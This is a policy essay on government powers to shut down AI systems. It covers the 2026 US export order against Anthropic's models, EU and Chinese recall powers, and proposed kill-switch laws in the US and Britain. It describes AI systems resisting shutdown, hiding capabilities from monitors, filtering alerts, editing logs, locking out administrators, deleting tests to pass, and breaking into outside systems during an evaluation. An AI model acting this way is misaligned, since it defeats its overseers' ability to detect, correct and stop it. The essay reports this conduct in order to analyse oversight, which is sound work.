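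No court has settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the judge with little to decide. Such challenges are hard because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the main statute on judicial review of government agencies. A challenger has to show a more basic fault, such as that the department exceeded the powers Congress gave it.

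The government did little internal review either. When a company applies for an export licence, the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review the application alongside Commerce. Kessler told the House committee that no such review took place before the Anthropic letter and that the law did not require one. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

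BIS did issue a public rule on remote use in November, but it concerns chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), companies now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that supplies more than a set amount of computing power to firms based in, or with a parent company in, China and certain other countries. Chips already installed can become subject to the rule if the data centre takes on such customers. BIS can also impose the requirement by notifying a single company, much as it did with Anthropic.

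The rule gives the government more influence over hosts but leaves its power over models uncertain. It removed model weights from the list of controlled items, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains, ending a Biden administration control that the Trump administration had declined to enforce. That was the one control that suited models reasonably well, but without it Commerce could presumably still send another letter. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would create a shutdown power in a separate statute.

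### Was the danger serious enough?

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, publicly made the government's case. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable, that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that export controls were a reluctant last resort. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

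Loveless offers a more general defence, arguing that if officials suspect foreigners can extract a dangerous capability, they should suspend access first and debate the technical details later. This reasoning is partly sound, because nobody can take back an answer that a foreign intelligence service has already copied. But it supports a suspension of a few days, while experts test the claim, better than one of nearly three weeks.

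Anthropic replied that the flaws Fable had found were minor and that other public models could find them too. It later reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had found the same flaws in its tests. It also said that every model it tried, even the small, older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one example of attack code. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release anything, because no known safeguard stops every jailbreak. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

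These were Anthropic's own tests, and it had a strong interest in the result. Its first statement mentioned only the discovery of flaws, while its later account acknowledged the attack code. Still, the outcome supports Anthropic's view of how dangerous this particular jailbreak was. The government accepted a new classifier and some promises after 18 days, and it reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable skills. Officials may have had secret evidence that would weaken this conclusion. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with it.

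Hoefer traces the dispute to a disagreement about when a model's capabilities justify control. One approach is to judge a model by how much it adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools. Under that approach, Anthropic's comparison with rival models is a strong defence. The other approach is to treat a dangerous capability as sufficient reason for control, however many other models have it. That makes the comparison irrelevant and would put nearly every leading model at risk of an order. The second approach is also easier to apply, because officials don't need to know what every other model can do.

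The government never said which approach it was taking. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests leading models, but there is no published standard for which test results lead to which restrictions. Without one, Anthropic couldn't know in advance what would trigger an order, or afterwards what would end it.

Anthropic's earlier cooperation with the government did not protect it. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share models with the government before release. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved its release. Kessler later said that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if developers did not follow the voluntary route, which suggests that the scheme was not entirely voluntary.

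The lack of a published standard also made it hard to rule out retaliation. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the June order. These events don't prove retaliation, but a published standard would have made the charge easy for the government to answer.

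### Why the order worked so quickly

The order worked even though the legal authority for it was doubtful. Anthropic could have kept the models running while it asked a court to rule, but it would have risked criminal charges. It complied and objected in public. Perplexity, by contrast, fought its injunction in court and had it set aside.

Anthropic also had the technical means to comply. It controlled access to every copy of the two models, including those customers reached through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Lutnick could therefore send the company one letter and have its staff carry out the order, without having to find any machines or obtain any passwords himself.

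Those means were crude, however, because Anthropic could only turn the models off for everybody or for nobody. An order aimed at foreigners therefore also cut off every American customer, including people who were using the models to find and repair security flaws. A developer that could verify nationality could have complied more narrowly, but it would have had to collect identity documents from a vast number of people, intruding on their privacy.

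The same letter would have achieved far less if Anthropic had published the weights, because no developer can recall published weights. Anthropic says other models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anyone can download Moonshot's models, so no American official can have Kimi switched off worldwide by writing to the company.

Governments can stop a commercial AI service when a law-abiding company runs it and still controls the accounts and machines behind it. The June 2026 shutdown does not establish that they can reliably stop AI systems in general. It is very weak evidence about a system that controls its own platform, because Anthropic's staff never lost control of the service.

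Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes a US national security memorandum, issued a week before the Anthropic letter, which says that no company should be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Allied governments had been relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, and in June they lost it through the kind of outside decision that the memorandum is meant to prevent for American forces. A military has good reason to want this protection, but in an emergency the developer, who may be the first to notice a fault, could have to wait for official permission to act.

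### What the European Union can order

Two provisions of the EU's AI Act are easy to confuse. One will require certain systems to have a stop function, and the other lets the European Commission have a model taken off the market.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, set credit scores or work inside medical devices, must design them so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. This applies only as far as it is appropriate and proportionate. The stop function is for the organisation using the system, not for officials. An ordinary shopping or coding agent may not count as high-risk.

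Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a law in force since 27 July, postponed it. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

Article 93 concerns general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. It allows the Commission to ask a provider to meet its legal duties, reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. For AI systems, the Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system that customers already use. These are formally "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one under Article 101.

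The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission can also fine a provider that gives it misleading information or refuses it access to a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A very profitable developer might choose to pay and carry on, which is harder under the criminal penalties in the American letter.

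These powers have been enforceable since 2 August 2026. By early December the Commission had publicly used only the mildest of them, the power to demand information, and had announced no restriction, withdrawal or recall. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data, and a separate set of questions covered safety and security. On 11 September, after several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier reminded developers that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases".

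The European procedure would probably be much slower than Lutnick's letter. The Commission would normally gather information, evaluate the model and hold a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. That seems very few for checking the work of developers with thousands of employees.

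In return, a provider has more opportunity to respond before it loses access to the market. Anthropic's talks with the government in June covered similar ground to a structured dialogue, but they took place after the models had been shut down. But the EU's standard for a recall is hardly more precise than the American one. Article 93 requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", so the main European safeguards are procedural.

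An EU withdrawal would also be easier to carry out accurately, because it would depend on where the model is offered, not who is using it. Anthropic could block EU customers by billing address and internet connection, with some mistakes, and keep serving everyone else. A model that was dangerous in itself would then keep running outside Europe.

### China's power to suspend a service

Chinese regulators have a comparable power over services. Under Article 21 of the interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, they can order a provider to suspend its service if it breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, or if the breach is serious. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China.

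Under Article 20, if a service offered to Chinese users from abroad breaks the rules, the national internet regulator is to notify the relevant bodies so they can take technical measures against it. Domestic network operators could then block the service without its developer's help, which neither Lutnick's letter nor Article 93 would achieve. The model would keep running on its foreign servers, and Chinese users who got round the block could still reach it.

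## What would the proposed kill-switch laws require?

Lutnick's letter worked because Anthropic could switch its models off, although no American law required it to have that ability. The kill-switch bills of 2026 would require large developers to have it, and some would also let a named official order a shutdown. None has become law. The most detailed American bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, may not cover the break-in at Hugging Face that its sponsors cite as a reason to pass it.

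### California's first attempt

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's safety bill for AI models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million of computing to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. That meant stopping the training, as well as the model and any modified versions that the developer controlled.

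People who publish model weights had worried that they would have to switch off copies on other people's computers, but Wiener made clear that the duty did not extend that far. The limit is fair, because a law shouldn't require the impossible. But it would have allowed a developer to publish dangerous weights, turn off its own servers when something went wrong, and achieve a "full shutdown" while thousands of copies kept running elsewhere.

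SB 1047 also placed duties on hosts of very large computing clusters, defined as linked machines capable of at least 10^20 calculations a second. At full speed, a cluster of that size could train a covered model in about 12 days. When a customer bought that much computing, the host would have had to identify the customer and be able to promptly shut down whatever the customer was using to train or run models. This would have let a second company shut a model down if the developer refused to act or had lost its own access. The AI Kill Switch Act has no equivalent requirement.

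Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, although smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. California's SB 53 (2025) requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not require an off switch.

### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act covers

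Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Under the bill, an AI system is "covered technology" if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company is a "covered entity" if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including the income of affiliated companies. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

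It is unclear how the revenue test applies to new models. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If the $500 million must come from the model itself, the Act could not have applied to Anthropic because of Fable until 2027 at the earliest. If income from a company's other expensive models also counts, Anthropic would probably have qualified at once. The second reading makes far more sense, but a company resisting a shutdown would have good reason to argue for the first. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could settle the question, because the bill requires it to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterward.

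The definition also includes companies that operate a system containing another company's model. A cloud company that sells access to another firm's model could therefore have to maintain its own off switch if it earned enough from the service. A company that only publishes weights for download would probably fall outside the Act, because it doesn't host the model for others or earn much from it directly.

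### What they would have to build

DHS would have 90 days to write rules for covered companies. The rules would require companies to maintain the ability to stop a model's inference (running a trained model to produce output), cut off its users, suspend accounts or patterns of use that the company or DHS considered risky, and shut the system down.

The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't define "shut down". SB 1047 specified that training had to stop too, and it limited the duty to copies of a model within the developer's control. The AI Kill Switch Act would leave DHS to decide whether training must stop and which copies are covered, so a company might not know what it had to build until the rules came out.

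The bill would require DHS only to consider mandating a graduated set of partial measures, although the Office of Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the ability to throttle a system as a requirement. The measures include slowing the model's output, giving it less computing power, disabling one capability, and moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. DHS would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

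It would be better to make the partial measures compulsory. If a hospital uses a covered model to sort urgent scans and the model starts misusing its internet access, DHS would want to cut off that access while the model keeps sorting scans. DHS can order that only if the company has already built a way to do it.

Another weakness is that the bill requires companies to maintain a shutdown capability but doesn't require anyone to test it. DHS inspects only after it has issued an order and the company has reported compliance. The bill also doesn't require the switch to be independent of the AI system, so a company might comply with a switch that the system could disable.

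### When DHS could order a shutdown

DHS could issue an emergency order once it had determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

1. The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
3. The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
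4. A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

The fourth kind is very broad. A coding agent that is told to make a program pass its tests and deletes the tests instead is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended. Such behaviour is common and usually harmless, yet a company would have to report it within 15 days, and DHS could issue an order over it. The order would have to be proportionate, so a shutdown would be hard to justify, but with so broad a definition, much would depend on officials' judgment.

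DHS can't give an emergency order until an incident has happened, which makes the power narrower than its supporters describe. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but under the text a credible risk is relevant only to the graduated measures that companies may have to prepare. The broad fourth category partly offsets this limit, since a system can pursue an unintended goal long before it hurts anyone.

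Lieu's office also says the bill addresses the problems behind the Fable and Mythos shutdown, when Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law". That is doubtful, because during Amazon's jailbreak Fable did not resist a shutdown or hide anything, and it pursued the goal its users had set. DHS might argue that Fable had acted against Anthropic's instructions in a high-stakes setting, but this stretches the idea of lost control to include an ordinary filter failure. If the argument failed, Commerce would have to use export law again.

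The Secretary of Homeland Security would make the decision through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither of those two could veto it, and no judge would have to approve it beforehand. The bill gives the department no direct access to developers' servers, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out, so the company would carry out the order itself.

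The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users about the order where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would have to verify compliance through an audit, operating data, an inspection or some other forensic review. This verification is a clear improvement on the injunction against Perplexity, which relied on the company's own declaration. Preserving the weights keeps the evidence and lets the company restart the model later. The FTC, by contrast, made Everalbum delete its models.

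A company that objected would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS would have five days to reply. If DHS did not reply, the bill would treat the request as refused. The order would remain in force throughout, so a company could wait a week for an answer with its model switched off. The company could also ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the order within 60 days. This is more protection than Anthropic had under export law, but the bill expressly offers court review only to the company that received the order, not to customers such as Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June shutdown.

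The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for when a model may return. DHS must report to Congress on each order but has no deadline for doing so. A developer could easily end up negotiating without a known standard to meet, as Anthropic did in June.

### Would it have covered the Hugging Face breach?

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) calls the Hugging Face incident "the breach behind the bill" but points out that the bill's definitions fit the incident poorly. The break-in began during an internal OpenAI evaluation, with a model the company had not released.

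The model's unreleased status is probably the smaller difficulty. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties, but the text applies that condition to the company. OpenAI sells other models and easily earns enough revenue from them to qualify. An unreleased model could still be "covered technology" because of its development cost. OpenAI's lawyers would reply that the dangerous system must itself be the one that is offered to outside customers and earns the revenue, and the wording gives them some support.

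The exemption for testing is a more serious obstacle. A covered incident must take place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses, and the bill defines it as testing in a controlled environment. DHS could argue that the agents left the controlled environment when they entered Hugging Face's systems. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing" or confine it to a controlled environment, and OpenAI has said the breach occurred during an evaluation.

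OpenAI could also argue that it intended the goal, since it has said that the evaluation prompted models to pursue "advanced exploitation", which means breaking into computer systems. The agents did that, but against a real company, Hugging Face. DHS could answer that nobody intended an attack on Hugging Face, and a court might well agree. The court would still have to find that the attack took place outside the test.

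Some exemption for testing is necessary. Developers deliberately try to provoke models into resisting shutdown or hiding what they can do, and requiring them to report every successful experiment as a national emergency would make no sense. But the bill needs one more sentence to end the exemption when a system under test affects computers or people outside the test.

The drafters may not have had this case in mind. The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. The sponsors have had time since then to amend it.

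Even with better definitions, an order would have come late, because the 15-day reporting period starts only when a company becomes aware of an incident, and OpenAI did not at first recognise the agents as its own. The failed automatic stop at OpenAI in September also involved an internal research model under test. The two incidents suggest that developers need a reliable off switch for their internal work, where the Act is weakest, at least as much as for their public services.

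### Is $20 million a day enough?

A company could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day for breaking the Act's general duties, and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. DHS would have to give notice and hold a hearing before imposing either penalty, and would consider the company's good faith and any earlier violations.

Axios reported in September 2026, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. That is about $192 million a day, so the maximum daily fine would take roughly a tenth of it. If an order closed a model that brought in more than a tenth of its revenue, a company of that size would lose more by obeying than by paying the fine. Because the fine is a fixed sum, it would be harshest on the companies with the least to gain from defying an order. For the smallest company the Act covers, with $500 million in annual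 revenue, it would amount to nearly 15 days' revenue for every day of defiance.

The EU's maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover, so it rises with a company's sales. On turnover of $70 billion, it would be $2.1 billion. The American fine would take 105 days to reach that amount.

The Act is stronger than this comparison suggests, because DHS could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could sue in a federal district court. A judge could then issue an injunction and, if the company still refused, hold it in contempt and set a fine large enough to hurt the company financially. For the biggest developers, this threat would probably matter more than the $20 million.

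A less noticeable provision could undermine both penalties. A violation caused by a "technical defect" doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this excuses even a company whose off switch fails during an emergency, as long as it repairs the switch in that time, though the drafters may have been thinking of late forms or incomplete reports.

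### Senator Kennedy's emergency button

John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch but would let the company decide when to use it. The New York Sun's *This Republican Senator Wants AI Labs To Create Their Own ‘Kill Switch’* describes a switch that could slow an agent down or halt it.

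Leaving the decision to companies avoids the risk of a government using the switch against a developer it dislikes. But it would have done nothing in June, when the company and the government disagreed about the danger. Kennedy's main worry is a system that improves itself until people can no longer control it. In that case the company would normally want to stop the system too, so focusing on whether the company can stop it makes some sense.

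On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, and Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay.

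### The British plan to shut down data centres

British campaigners, by contrast, focused on data centres. Labour MP Alex Sobel worked with the campaign group ControlAI on an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services and extends them to data centres. Eleven other MPs signed it, including Labour and Conservative members. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would let the government make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or the AI systems they run, in an emergency. The Commons had not considered the amendment by 3 June, and two weeks later the bill was before the House of Lords.

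Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed a revised version there. His clause, printed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), also applies to companies that deploy AI systems on a substantial scale. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise of an important computer network, and that this had created a catastrophic risk to essential services, national security or human life. The clause covers people who use AI for an attack as well as systems that act on their own. DHS would find it much harder to bring people who use AI for an attack within the American definitions.

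The clause would require more preparation than the AI Kill Switch Act would. Data centres and AI providers would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, give the minister a secure line of communication and hold regular emergency exercises. They could restart only after reporting on what had happened and taking steps to prevent it from happening again. Anyone who failed in these duties could go to prison for up to two years.

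It also covers cases where a company will not act. The minister, or a person the minister had designated, could close the premises and turn the systems off directly if the minister reasonably believed that an operator was breaching these duties or was about to. An American official with an order under the AI Kill Switch Act would still depend on the company's staff to carry it out.

The minister would have to explain a shutdown to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate. The High Court could cancel the minister's requirements and order compensation, but the clause appears to offer this only to companies whose premises or systems officials have taken over. A company that obeyed a shutdown order would have to rely on ordinary judicial review. In the Lords version, even this limited right is unclear because a new paragraph on penalties changed the numbering and left the cross-references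 wrong, though the error would be easy to fix.

A bigger problem is that the machines may be abroad. If an AI system on servers in Virginia were attacking the British electricity grid, closing a data centre in Slough would not stop the attack, and it might cut off hospitals and banks that used the same data centre. The Lords version would at least allow an order to the foreign company providing the system, but British officials could not enter the site and turn the system off themselves.

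In ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the powers but argued that British dependence on foreign technology companies gives those companies, and foreign governments, a kill switch over Britain. He wanted the state to buy more from British suppliers, of which Civo is one. The June shutdown, which also cut off British users, still supports his warning about dependence.

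The government opposed the amendment, saying "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. The amendment could not pass in Grand Committee without the government's agreement, because the Lords do not vote at that stage and a single objection can stop an amendment.

Ministers preferred other powers, set out in amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026). These would let them order an essential service, on national security grounds, to stop using or disable a supplier's product. A minister could make a water company disconnect an AI agent from its pumps while the agent's developer, perhaps in another country, kept serving its other customers. Such an order would do much less damage than closing a data centre, and British officials could enforce it against a company in Britain.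 It would not help against an AI system that attacked the water company from outside.

In October the government added a clause about AI developers themselves. Elle Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models, with sanctions for those that refused. Smith objected that Parliament would have little more than a day to examine it.

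### Too broad, or not much use?

Paul objected that Kennedy's bill was an open-ended mandate that could spread through the whole economy. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Kennedy replied, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*, that the bill was imperfect but necessary because senators would otherwise never act. He may be right about senators, but his answer leaves unclear which software companies the law would cover.

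Lieu and Moran address this better with two financial tests, which would exclude nearly every maker of medical software. The prescription tool could still stop working if it ran on a covered model and DHS shut that model down. The doctor would then need a backup far more than a kill switch. The bill lists backups among the graduated measures but does not require them.

The tests will also become outdated. Computing tends to get cheaper, so a model as capable as one that costs $100 million to develop today may cost much less in a few years and fall below the limit. Newsom made a similar objection to SB 1047. The annual update of the definitions is a reasonable remedy if DHS uses it.

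Others doubt that such laws would help much even with the right scope. Writing well before these bills, Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute argued in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) that hostile states and criminals would ignore controls on powerful AI, and that governments should deal with particular harmful uses instead of restraining the technology as a whole. He was mainly criticising licences and international limits, which restrain the technology more than a duty to maintain an off switch does. But his point about compliance still applies, because the AI Kill Switch Act would bind a few large companies that already obey the law and do nothing about a copied model on a criminal's server.

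Connor Leahy of ControlAI, who supports the bill, calls it a step in the right direction and says that more work is needed on superintelligent AI. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another supporter, argues that no law now guarantees that the biggest developers can stop their own systems. Anthropic was able to stop its public models in June, but a company under commercial pressure might let that ability lapse or never extend it to a new product. The leading developers already have much of what the bill demands for their public services, so complying should cost them a modest amount.

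Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network goes further, claiming that developers with good controls will release products faster and win more customers. This is plausible for banks and hospitals, which are accountable for what their software does, though he offers no evidence for it. Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut systems down. Few people would tell a pollster they opposed an off switch, and the figure is weak evidence of whether they would accept a particular minister using it.

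Officials and attackers may also try to use any switch a company builds, and that risk depends more on the switch's design than on the wording of these bills.

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

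The bill also competes with the FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which would require developers of the most capable models to write plans for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside audits. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped in September for a November hearing and thought Congress could combine the act with other AI bills for a December vote. He and Lieu disagree about how far federal rules should displace state ones. Lieu wants states to remain free to go further, whereas the FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop them from adding duties in the areas it covers.

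Lieu's chances of passing a bill should improve in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats. A bill would still need the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

Kennedy's bill has made no reported progress since Paul's objection. Just before that objection, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on it or on the rival AI bills from Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley. Kennedy's bill too will lapse in January, when his party loses control of the Senate.

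In Britain, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was due to reach its last main stage for amendments on 26 October, and techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* still called it a bill in early November. There has been no report that Parliament added the shutdown clause. The government's new powers over AI companies will need further regulations, and ministers have promised to consult the industry first.

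## Why can an order fail against a system that runs its own platform?

Lutnick's letter, Judge Chesney's injunction and the proposed DHS orders all depend on someone at a company being able to stop the software. There may be no such person if the company has let the system run its machines, accounts or monitoring. Even if someone can stop it, an order can fail because hospitals or power stations depend on the system and nobody is willing to switch it off. The system keeps running in both cases, so a judge may find it hard to tell them apart, but a fine affects them differently.

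Suppose an American hospital group uses an AI agent to manage its computer systems. The agent starts copying patients' records to an outside company, a patient sues, and a judge orders the group to stop it.

### From the alarm to a stopped system

For the order to work, someone has to notice the copying and an authority has to decide to act. The order then has to reach the hospital group, and someone there has to have a working control. The control has to reach every copy of the agent, and someone has to verify that it did. A failure at any of these six steps can leave the agent running.

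**Noticing.** The operator's monitoring software usually raises the alarm. If the agent manages that software, the hospital sees only the alerts that the agent passes on. An agent told to reduce false alarms might filter out alerts about its own work without any intent to deceive. There may also be very little time. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an AI failure could spread through connected networks in minutes, whereas an industrial accident unfolds over hours or days. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited outside checking. But outsiders can notice too, as Hugging Face did in July.

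A judge deciding whether to issue an order needs evidence, and much of it may sit in logs that the agent can edit. Officials would also struggle to know when to step in, because Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, warns that improvising the entire response would probably take too long in an AI crisis. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that shutting down power or other critical infrastructure over a wide area requires extremely high confidence that the threat is real, but concedes that officials may not get such confidence quickly.

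**Receiving the order** is the easiest step, as long as nobody relies on email. If the agent sorts the group's messages, a notice emailed to the legal department may never reach a lawyer. Handing the papers to a director avoids this problem. Delivery is hard only when nobody knows whose system it is.

An order can fail because the person giving it has no working control. The head of IT has every right to stop the agent, but she may find that her password no longer works or that her command goes to a program the agent manages, because her usual controls depend on the agent.

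Even a control that works may stop only one copy of a system. In NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, imagines AI spreading a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. He says that people would then have to interrupt every copy at the same time, device by device. According to TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, the British government similarly objected to a national kill switch because blocking a model in one place would not stop people from hosting and misusing it elsewhere.

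Gulf News warns that a quiet dashboard can suggest that a problem has ended while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. If the agent also runs the dashboard, the hospital's sworn declaration that it has complied is very weak evidence. A mistake in verifying the shutdown can undo all the earlier work. Gruetzemacher points out that people who restore networks before removing the system are roughly back where they started.

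Outsiders can make up for some of these failures. The patient's lawyer can find the leak, and an independent investigator can check the result. But an outsider can stop the agent only by controlling something it needs, so the outcome depends mostly on who else has access to the machines it runs on.

### How much of the platform does the system control?

The more control an AI system has over its platform, the less its operator can generally do, and the more a judge or minister has to rely on orders to other parties.

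| What the system controls | What its operator can still do | Who else could usefully receive an order |
|---|---|---|
| No administrative rights | End the session and revoke the system's access | Host and developer, though the operator can normally manage alone |
| Administrator credentials in its operator's account | Ask others for help, if the system has locked staff out | Host, which can restore or suspend the account; developer, if it serves the model |
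| Its operator's deployment and monitoring | Give a stop command without knowing whether it worked | Host and developer, once somebody has raised the alarm |
| Accounts that pay for its hosting | Help investigators | Host; bank or payment company; developer, if it still serves the model |
| Machines where no host can revoke its access | Help investigators | Owners of the individual machines; network and power companies |

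An AI system without administrative rights is no harder to stop than other software. This was true of Perplexity's Assistant and Claude Fable 5, because their makers could stop them through servers the makers controlled. Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, calls an emergency shutdown "theoretically and practically possible" for a centralised system entirely under its operator's control. He thinks it becomes much harder once AI programs have permission to act on other software and machines, NDTV reports.

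Administrator credentials make a large difference because a system that holds them can often remove the other administrators. If that happens, the hospital group has to ask its cloud company for help. The cloud company sees an account in good order with valid credentials, and the caller who claims to be the real customer could be a fraudster. A court order is particularly useful here because it gives the company a reason to believe the caller, and some protection if the account's apparent owner complains.

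If the agent runs the hospital's monitoring and its deployment (installing and starting programs), an order to stop it can fail even if nobody is locked out. The head of IT gives the command, the agent may or may not carry it out, and the agent reports the result. The cloud company could shut the agent down in minutes, but the hospital has no reason to ask when its own screen shows that the agent has stopped. Because nothing looks wrong, this is probably the most dangerous arrangement that a company might set up deliberately.

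The hospital rents its machines from one company and its model from another, so two outside companies could help. A leading AI developer, however, may both operate and host its own model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) notes that some leading AI firms manage their own data centres. If such a firm lost control of an agent that ran its internal platform, a court that needed someone else to carry out its order might have to turn to the electricity supplier.

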